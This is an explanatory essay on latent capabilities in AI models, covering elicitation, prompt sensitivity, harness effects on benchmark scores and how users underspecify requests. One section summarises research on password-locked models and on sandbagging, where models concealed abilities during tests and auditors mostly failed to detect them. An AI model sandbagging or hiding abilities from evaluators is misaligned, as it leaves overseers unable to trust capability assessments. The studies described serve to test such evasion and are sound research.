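Some of these can be true of a model while others are false of it at the same time. The archivist mostly needs the first. A developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities also has to consider the others, because some people will try much harder than an ordinary user to draw those abilities out.

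### Why the first two senses fail as definitions

A model can have a capability that it doesn't show on an ordinary request. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model that answers a physics question correctly for one user and wrongly for the next has the same knowledge of physics both times. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it in a particular situation. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks her first language. To find out how good her second language is, someone has to give her a reason to speak it.

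"On some prompt" is too weak a test, because a prompt can contain the answer. If the archivist types out all the names and dates and asks for a table, even a model that can't read the register will give her a correct one. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore say that a model has a capability if it shows it on some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. To test whether a model can translate single French words into English, they would allow a prompt that asks it to imitate a professional translator, but not one that includes a French-English dictionary. They call a capability hidden from someone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out, so the same capability can be hidden from the archivist but familiar to the developer.

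Many prompts fall between the instruction and the dictionary. The archivist might add that in this script a lower-case *e* looks much like an *n*. This hint supplies some knowledge, but she can check how much by trying it on pages she hasn't described to the model. If the model reads surnames that appear nowhere in her prompt, the hint didn't supply them. A model that answers "Johann" whenever a boy's name is blurred will often guess right, so she should also check whether the answer changes when the name on the page does.

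Averaging over many questions and wordings is another way to exclude lucky prompts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score, over a range of questions *q* and prompts *p*, stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives minor changes of wording:

E[*m*(*q*, *p*)] ≥ τ

Here *m* is the score on one question with one prompt, and E is the average. The result depends on whose prompts go into the average. A model might score below the baseline on prompts written by newcomers and well above it on prompts written by specialists.

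*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a different approach, which looks for a circuit in the network that can perform the function. By this definition, a model has a capability for addition if it contains an adding circuit, even if the circuit is never active. This may suit researchers who study the network, but it doesn't help a user who needs the model to add numbers.

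### A definition that includes the effort

All of these definitions leave open how hard someone has to try to get a model to show an ability. Elicitation is any means of doing this, such as prompting, examples, tools or further training. A workable definition can specify the elicitation effort. A model then has an ability, relative to that effort, if people who make the effort get the model to succeed at a stated rate on representative tasks without supplying the solutions themselves.

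The effort includes the wording, the number of attempts, the harness, any further training and any special permission. A latent capability is an ability that a model shows under some form of elicitation but not in response to ordinary requests. The drawback is that "What can this model do?" no longer has a single answer. Two people who disagree about whether a model can read the register may both be right, if one uploaded a blurred page and asked once while the other cropped each entry and asked five times.

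Three awkward cases test the definition.

Suppose a chat product refuses to identify a stranger in a photograph. The product lacks this ability relative to an ordinary user's effort, but may have it relative to the effort of a company tester who can switch the refusal off. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the tester would succeed, since a model can also refuse a task that it would have failed.

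**A task that needs a tool.** Under the definition, the ability to report this morning's news belongs to the model and its search tool together. But a tool can have the same role as the French dictionary. If a product sends the archivist's photograph to a separate handwriting program and the model only repeats the result, a much weaker model would do just as well. Changing the model while keeping the tool would show this. A company that wants to use the same model in another product should care which component read the handwriting, even if the archivist may not.

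**A task solved once in a hundred tries.** *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether a correct answer is among the responses the model can produce at all. If the chance of success in one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and three hundred give 95%. So the model can be said to have the ability if it is allowed three hundred attempts, but not if it is allowed only one, provided that someone can recognise a success. A programmer can run three hundred versions of a program through a set of tests and keep one that passes. A tenant with three hundred conflicting answers about her deposit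 has no such test, so she can't use the three or so that are correct.

Researchers set different thresholds for counting such tasks as capabilities. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* requires a success rate above a threshold that is typically between 0.1% and 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats success rates below about 2.3% as effectively zero. A task that a model solves once in 200 tries (0.5%) could therefore count as a capability under the first paper's threshold but not under the second's.

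A low average can also come from two different problems. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes them using a hypothetical model that attempts ten tasks several times each. In one case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on every attempt. Both patterns could produce an overall pass rate of 60%. Retrying is pointless for the four failed tasks in the first case and sensible for most tasks in the second, but a user who sees one failure can't tell which case applies.

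### One added sentence

The best-known example of a latent capability dates from 2022. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) tested an OpenAI model on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. The prompts were "zero-shot", meaning that they contained no worked examples. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step," which prompted the model to write out its working before its answer. This written working is called a chain of thought.

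The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so it passes the dictionary test. The usual explanation is that a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has written that eight boxes hold 48 pencils can use the 48 in its next step. Park and colleagues mention a similar result on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, where models did poorly on several tasks until researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning.

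Someone who used the 2022 model without knowing the sentence would have seen it fail more than four problems in five, and could reasonably have concluded that it was bad at arithmetic. Developers have since begun to elicit this kind of ability through training instead of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains its models to reason in private messages before they reply or use a tool. An ability that was latent in 2022 is therefore now available on an ordinary request, and the old sentence would probably add little.

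### Abilities that ordinary prompts cannot reach yet

Kojima and colleagues tested a finished model, while Park and colleagues studied models during training to find out whether an ability can exist before ordinary prompts bring it out. They used small image generators that made 32-by-32-pixel pictures, so that they could control all the training data.

Researchers trained a model on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for a small blue circle, a combination absent from its training data. The request was a set of numbers representing size and colour. Early in training, the model produced something close to one of the three kinds of circle it was trained on. After about 8,000 training steps (small adjustments to the numbers in the network), some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost every time, while others never did.

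The researchers then tried two other methods on copies of the models saved earlier in training. They either added the component that corresponded to "blue" to the network's internal activity or asked for a stronger blue than the one they wanted. Both methods worked consistently in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps onward. For roughly the next 2,000 steps, the models could make small blue circles but didn't when asked in the normal way.

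Adding "blue" to the network was not enough by itself to supply the answer, because the same intervention failed before the 6,000-step point. Park and colleagues also took the part of a fully trained model that processes requests and put it into copies from earlier in training. These copies responded to ordinary requests from about the same point in training at which the other two methods began to work. This suggests that later training mainly connected the request to an ability the model already had.

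In one experiment with photographs of celebrities, a model had to combine "female" and "with hat." After two million training steps, it still didn't do so on ordinary prompts, although changes inside the network produced the right pictures. Judged by what an ordinary user could get it to do, the model lacked the ability.

Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire abilities suddenly, and that ordinary prompts may not elicit them. Their evidence comes mostly from coloured shapes, and they acknowledge that real concepts are often more complicated. The experiments do show that an ability and the means of prompting for it can develop at different times.

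### Models trained to hide an ability

When researchers fail to bring out an ability in an ordinary model, they don't know whether the model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained language models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. They could measure how much of a model's ability a method recovered by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password.

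The main method was further training on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter carries much less information than a whole program. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

Even when the researchers had no correct answers to train a model on, they could let it try, mark its attempts right or wrong, and train it on the results. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. One was so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a good solution to learn from. A capability that appears once in a hundred attempts therefore matters to developers as well as users, because training can build on a rare success.

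These results may be too encouraging, because the researchers had hidden the abilities in a way that was easy to reverse. Abilities that stay hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a small experiment, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had it added after training.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned the same idea into a contest. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during tests, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team tried to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and measurements of activity inside the networks. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging. When the rules allowed it to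 train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of the models that were hiding capabilities. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement after training didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

The same ambiguity affects the fourth sense of "can." If a model reads the register after training on one transcribed page, it probably knew most of the script already, since one page teaches so little. If it needed ten thousand pages, the developer has taught it the script. There is no sharp line between the two cases, and Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability excludes abilities that only further training brings out.

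### Same model, two scores

A recent test of a leading model shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score compares a model's play with a human baseline, so it is not simply the share of games completed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026. These are the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by how much reasoning the testers set the model to do:

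| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they keep from the model's earlier turns. The Standard harness keeps only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations instead of dropping the early parts.

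OpenAI had explained in July why this matters, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the test. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see a list of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. When the reasoning was kept and long histories were condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

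Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. The Provider Adapter therefore passes the dictionary test, and the higher scores reflect an ability that Astra already had. The harness doesn't fully explain those scores, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help. That comparison is rough because Sol was tested on a different set of games.

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the effort level is the same, the gap ranges from about 36 points at "max" to about 80 at "low." The better result also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098, partly because the model didn't have to keep repeating its work.

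The 99.9% and 62.7% scores are both valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

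These results have little to do with how users word their requests. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, already retain reasoning and condense long conversations, so people who use those products don't need to discover the settings. But a programmer who builds a product on the model needs to know about these settings, and could otherwise conclude that the model is poor at long tasks. The results are also limited evidence about work outside the games, whose rules and goals are fixed. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

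A harness can also contribute much more than memory. In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, which is consistent with the definition above.

### Using one model to explore another

All of these studies started with an ability that somebody had already thought to test. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, wanted to find abilities that nobody had thought of. They gave one model, which they call the scientist, the job of inventing tasks for another, the subject. The two can be copies of the same model. The procedure repeats these steps:

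1. The program keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It shows the scientist a random selection.
2. The scientist proposes a new kind of task and writes it as a short computer program, with specific examples, instructions for the subject and a method of scoring. It checks its work for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject copes.
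3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new."
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Where there is a single right answer, code does the scoring. Otherwise a language model acts as judge.
5. The task goes into the archive, as a discovered capability if the subject consistently succeeds and as a failure if it consistently fails.

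With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about ten cents each. They included logic puzzles, programming, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts. GPT-4o solved a new version of a well-known logic riddle with 17 clues but failed a task that most people would expect to be easier. When the scientist asked it to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and change "dog" to "cat," it did not replace "dog."

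Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results, and these reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgement, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. However, the automatic scores were slightly too high, and they were less reliable on very difficult tasks, where a surprising ability would be most interesting. A developer would therefore want a person to confirm any striking success.

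The archive was also far from complete. A little over a quarter of the rounds produced something new, and about a fifth still did at the end. The tasks found depended on which model acted as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from Anthropic, took that role, it invented 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o. Many of them were stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. GPT-4o's abilities were the same in both experiments, but the second scientist proposed different tasks.

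The method only covered single requests in text, so it could not have revealed that a model can read old handwriting. Lu and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to existing tests. The method can also summarise its findings in a report for developers, who would learn about tasks they hadn't considered. An archivist would still have to search through more than a thousand tasks to find the ones that matter to her.

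### Why a failed test proves little

A single success can show that a model has an ability, at least with the effort that went into producing it. The main precautions are to check that the prompt didn't contain the answer and that the model wasn't guessing or repeating something it had memorised. If a local historian has published a transcription of the baptism register online, the text may have been in the model's training data. The archivist can rule out memorisation by testing the model on an unpublished page.

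Failures are much harder to interpret. If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the chance that it fails all *K* attempts with the same prompt is (1 − *p*)^*K*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*K*, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the failures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* applies this rule to 128 attempts to get its 2.3% figure. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

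More attempts can bring this limit down, but only for the same prompt, harness and settings. A researcher in 2022 could have run the MultiArith problems thousands of times and obtained a precise figure near 17.7%, without learning that adding one sentence to the prompt would raise it to 78.7%. Greenblatt and colleagues say it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability because someone may still find a prompt that works. Nobody can try every prompt, and further training and new tools add more possibilities.

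It is easier to confirm that a system lacks a capability when the task requires information the system doesn't have. A chat product with no connection to the payroll database can't look up an employee's salary, however a manager words the question, and the company can confirm this by checking which tools the product includes. Developers can't yet rule out a skill by inspecting a network's weights.

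The failure of several different methods is also stronger evidence that an ability is absent than repeated failures of one method. In the experiments with coloured circles, ordinary requests, exaggerated requests and changes inside the network all failed before about 6,000 steps, so it is reasonable to think the network didn't have the ability yet.

A failed search is also stronger evidence that an ability is absent if the method has previously found abilities known to exist. Researchers can test a method on password-locked models, but *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that earlier ones were easy to unlock, so a method may have succeeded on them only because the lock was weak. The paper therefore proposes test models that keep their abilities hidden under both prompting and further training.

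Most users don't have the time or means to do any of this. A few failed attempts give the archivist good reason to go back to typing, but they don't justify telling her colleague that the model can't read the script.

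## How much the wording of a prompt matters

When the archivist's first request fails, she can try again in different words. Whether this is worth her time depends on prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's performance changes when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same questions in several wordings or layouts.

Suppose four formats of a prompt score 40%, 62%, 71% and 75%. The spread, which is the best score minus the worst, is 35 points. The mean is 62%, so a user who picks a format at random will score, on average, 13 points below the best format. The spread can only grow or stay the same as researchers try more formats, so some studies report the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean.

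All of these figures can hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets only the first five of ten questions right with one wording and only the last five right with another, it scores 50% both times and the spread is zero, but the outcome of every question has changed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes a measure that would reveal this: output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under every format. In this example, it is zero.

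### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. One version of a prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:". Another might put the labels in capitals, change the punctuation after them, or add a line break between the parts. The researchers generated these variants with a set of rules that allowed only choices people commonly make.

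They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks, all with a fixed set of possible answers. Running every format on every question would have taken a lot of computation, so their program tested formats on small batches of questions. It used half of its allotted computation to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, and in each search it tested the promising formats on more questions.

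The largest spread was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5 points. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions. No format was best for every model. When the researchers compared two sizes of LLaMA-2, switching formats turned one model's lead of at least two points into a deficit of at least two points about 14% of the time.

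These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and the prompts contained worked examples in a rigid layout that few people would type into a chat product. Other studies of models from that generation also found large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a larger model trained for conversation.

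### How much of the sensitivity came from the scoring

Sclar and colleagues mainly scored a model by checking which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability. Other studies use a program that searches the model's reply for an answer in a set form, such as "(B)". The program might mark a reply wrong because it gives the text of option B without the letter. Changing the prompt's format can therefore lower the score even when the model's answer is still correct.

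Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models questions from six standard tests, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. They scored the results with the usual rigid methods where available, and also with a language model as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer.

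Under rigid scoring, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable across templates, as the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 would mean the same order every time). On a mathematics test whose scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results, as expected if rigid scoring caused the instability.

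This is good evidence about average scores, but less reassuring about single answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues consider the 73% high, which is reasonable for someone comparing models, but a user with one question has more reason to care about the 27%.

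Judges can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a pair of equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two responses. One judge preferred the same response under both instructions on eight questions out of ten, and the other on seven. The test was very small, and choosing between two responses is harder than comparing a reply with a known answer. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge's verdicts agreed closely with the human markers', and a second judge gave similar results on ARC-Challenge.

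Some of the sensitivity to wording found in older studies may also come from the kind of prompt they used. Many prompts gave the model a text and a blank for the answer, without stating the task or the possible answers. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten of these minimal prompts with ten that stated both. For the basic version of LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the fuller prompts raised the mean score from 44% to 57% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to less than one. Measurements inside the networks showed little difference between the two kinds of prompt until the final layers, which suggests that the models could often do the task with minimal prompts but failed to output the answer.

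Fuller prompts didn't always help. They did worse than minimal prompts at sorting news articles by topic when the researchers scored answers by probability. The study also covered only small models, none larger than LLaMA-2 13B.

### Politeness, expert roles and working step by step

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested some of the advice people share about prompts. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question."

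Overall, politeness made no significant difference to GPT-4o. The smaller model did a few points better with "please" on one of three standards of success. But on individual questions, switching between "please" and "I order you" changed GPT-4o's success rate by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Each prompt was tried 100 times, so chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. Users can't take advantage of them, though, because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work better on a given question.

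The format instruction had a clearer effect. The standard prompt asked the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is" followed by its choice. Without that instruction, the share of questions GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 12.1. The share they got right on more than half of the attempts barely changed. The instruction therefore seems to have made the answers more consistent without helping the models solve many more questions.

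Another popular technique is to give the model a role, such as "math teacher" or "tax expert." Penn Today, the university's news site, reports that the fourth paper in the Wharton series found evidence against this advice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all given. Meincke told the site that people had assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today."

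Instructions such as "Let's think step by step" are also less necessary now that models tend to write out their working unprompted. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives an example in which a mathematics model called Mathstral, given only the problem, produced a complete, correct solution. The paper questions whether such models still benefit from being told how to reason, and suggests that the instructions may even interfere.

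### Newer models and agents

A stronger model might be expected to ignore typos and stray punctuation. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested this with eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They altered the questions in four ways and recorded the largest drop in accuracy that each kind of change caused. These are the drops in percentage points for three of the models, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

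| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar errors | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models handled extra characters around the prompt far better than the small Llama model did, but errors within words still reduced their accuracy. Paraphrasing did little harm to most of the eight models. This may be partly because another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and could have tidied the questions.

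Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three of the most damaging changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures don't show how it would do with more. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once. Some answers would have changed on a second run of the same prompt, so their estimate of how often a new wording changes an answer is an upper limit.

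Random variation matters even more for agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on research-style tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times with identical instructions and also with five paraphrases, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription."

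Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of identical runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36, and the score falls to 0.04 if it succeeds on three. They found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Models varied a lot in how sensitive they were to paraphrase, and the latest ones did modestly better. Most agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions.

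More reasoning does not necessarily help agents either. In most of the settings tested in *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), models that reasoned before acting were less robust to noisy information than models that didn't. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise and sometimes invented explanations that made it seem sensible.

### Irrelevant form and missing content

A typo that leaves a question readable shouldn't change the answer, and a model that gets the question wrong because of it has a defect. Omitting the year from a question about tax rates is different, because the answer depends on the year. To separate the two cases, Romanou and colleagues counted a change as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. In the sample they checked, 99.8% of altered questions kept all the crucial information.

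Better training can reduce the first kind of sensitivity, and could in principle eliminate it, but it can't supply content missing from the prompt. Suppose 100 people send the request "Write a TODO app," and 60 want it for a phone while 40 want it for a web browser. If a model has only those words and must deliver one app, it can satisfy at most 60 people, however capable it is. To do better, it needs more information, such as the answer to a follow-up question or notes on the user's earlier requests.

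Some wording changes fall between these cases. When the nurse replaced "dry" with "understated" in her request for a toast, she changed the meaning slightly, so a slightly different toast was not a defect.

Users can find it hard to notice what a prompt leaves out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, which has several possible meanings, from an underspecified one, which poses a clear problem but omits facts needed to solve it. A user may spot another meaning by rereading an ambiguous request, but nothing in an underspecified request shows that facts are missing. The model may fill the gap with an assumption and answer confidently.

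Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how a question's wording affects three agents that search for sources and write long reports. They took complete questions and removed details such as the period or the criteria for a comparison. They also replaced technical terms with vaguer ones, such as "NSAIDs," a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, with "pain relievers." They then judged the reports against the original questions.

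When a prompt lost even one kind of detail, the reports met the original need significantly less well. The agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. But in the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as before. A user could therefore check every citation without discovering that the report answered a different question.

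The effect of an incomplete prompt depends on what is missing. Suppose the archivist gives an agent access to her files and asks for a spreadsheet of the baptisms. She might fail to say which details she wants (the goal), where the photographs are (the context), or that it must leave illegible names blank (a constraint). *AM-Bench* (2026) compares these three kinds of omission, counting unclear and missing information together. Problems with the goal cut agents' task completion rate by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Problems with the context mainly made agents use more computation. Problems with the constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance with them by 73 points. The archivist would probably notice an unfinished spreadsheet but might miss guessed names in a finished one.

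*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes tests with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt didn't mention, but not consistently, and they were more likely to stop meeting these after an update than requirements the prompt stated. However, putting all the requirements in a single prompt hurt performance, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions.

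### What to conclude from one failure

One failure is usually weak evidence that a system can't do a task, and the more the wording of the prompt matters, the weaker it is. Suppose the archivist thinks there is a 50% chance that her chat product can read the register, and that if it can, half of the prompts she might write would work. After one failure, the chance that it can read the register falls to 33%. If a second, unrelated prompt also fails, the chance falls to 20%. If she had expected 95% of her prompts to work on a product that can read the register, a single failure would have reduced the chance to about 5%.

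As models become less sensitive to wording, a failure becomes stronger evidence that they can't do the task, provided the request contained everything the model needed. Adding "please" or replacing a word with a synonym is unlikely to help much with a short, complete question to a recent model. For a long task given to an agent, it can be worth running the same request again, because the result may vary even if the prompt doesn't change.

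On her second attempt, the archivist would do best to give the model better input. She could upload a sharper photograph, crop it to a single entry, or say that the text is nineteenth-century German.

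## How people write requests and what they leave out

The archivist can only send a sharper photograph or name the script if she knows that doing so would help. In most experiments on wording, researchers or their programs altered test questions that already contained the information needed to answer them. People who write their own requests also have to decide what to include, and they often leave something out.

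People may leave details out because they can't articulate what they want. The nurse would recognise a toast in her own dry style, but she can't describe that style to a chatbot. Or people may know what they want but not what to tell the system. The archivist could easily say that her register dates from the nineteenth century if she realised that the date matters. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since a list of details to include would help the archivist but not the nurse.

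### Instructing a chatbot to act as a chef

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked people without expertise in AI to write a chatbot's instructions. For the study, they built BotDesigner, software for creating chatbots from plain-language instructions alone (Schmidt Sciences, *Community Perspective* profile of co-author Qian Yang). The chatbots ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

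According to a summary on the blog Chuniversiteit, participants started with a bot that could list a recipe's ingredients and steps, and had to make it act like a professional chef guiding an amateur through the recipe. The bot was supposed to joke and chat, use analogies, simplify difficult concepts, and check that the amateur had finished each step.

All the participants managed to revise their instructions, but they did so unsystematically. They tended to focus on a single conversation without checking how the bot behaved in others. They also generalized from a single success or failure. If an instruction works in half of all conversations, half the people who test it once will see it succeed and may think it reliable, while the rest may discard it.

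Participants also treated the bot as if it were human. A trainee chef who hears that a customer is nervous will slow down, explain more and ask if anything is unclear. GPT-3 might do none of this unless the instructions spelled it out. Current models follow instructions much better, so talking to them like people is less of a mistake than it was in 2023. Testing an instruction only once is still a mistake, because agents often fail on a second, identical run.

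*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes similar habits among 16 people who asked AI assistants for help with software. One said, "I think it works same as a search engine." Another typed keywords from the task and then needed several rounds of clarification. Only two participants got the output they wanted from an assistant called SoftAIBot, and they did so by breaking the task into steps in their prompts. Participants had prompt-writing guidelines but called them "not necessary" because they found it faster to revise their own attempts. The paper compares this to the "active user paradox," in which people skip instructions that would save them time because they want to get on with the job.

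The chef study gave its participants a description of the goal, so they mostly had trouble anticipating how the system would respond. The person who typed keywords seems to have had the same trouble.

### Ten medical scenarios

Leaving out a detail matters more when someone is deciding whether to call an ambulance. In a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people make such decisions (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine).

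Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so readers had to pick out what mattered.

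The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

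The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

The results for choosing a course of action were closer. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and the people using them less than 44.2%. The users' results weren't significantly different from the control group's. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

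### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see how much was lost at each stage.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
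| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost between the full scenario and the conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. More than half of the loss therefore happened after a model had already mentioned a relevant condition, too late for better prompts to help.

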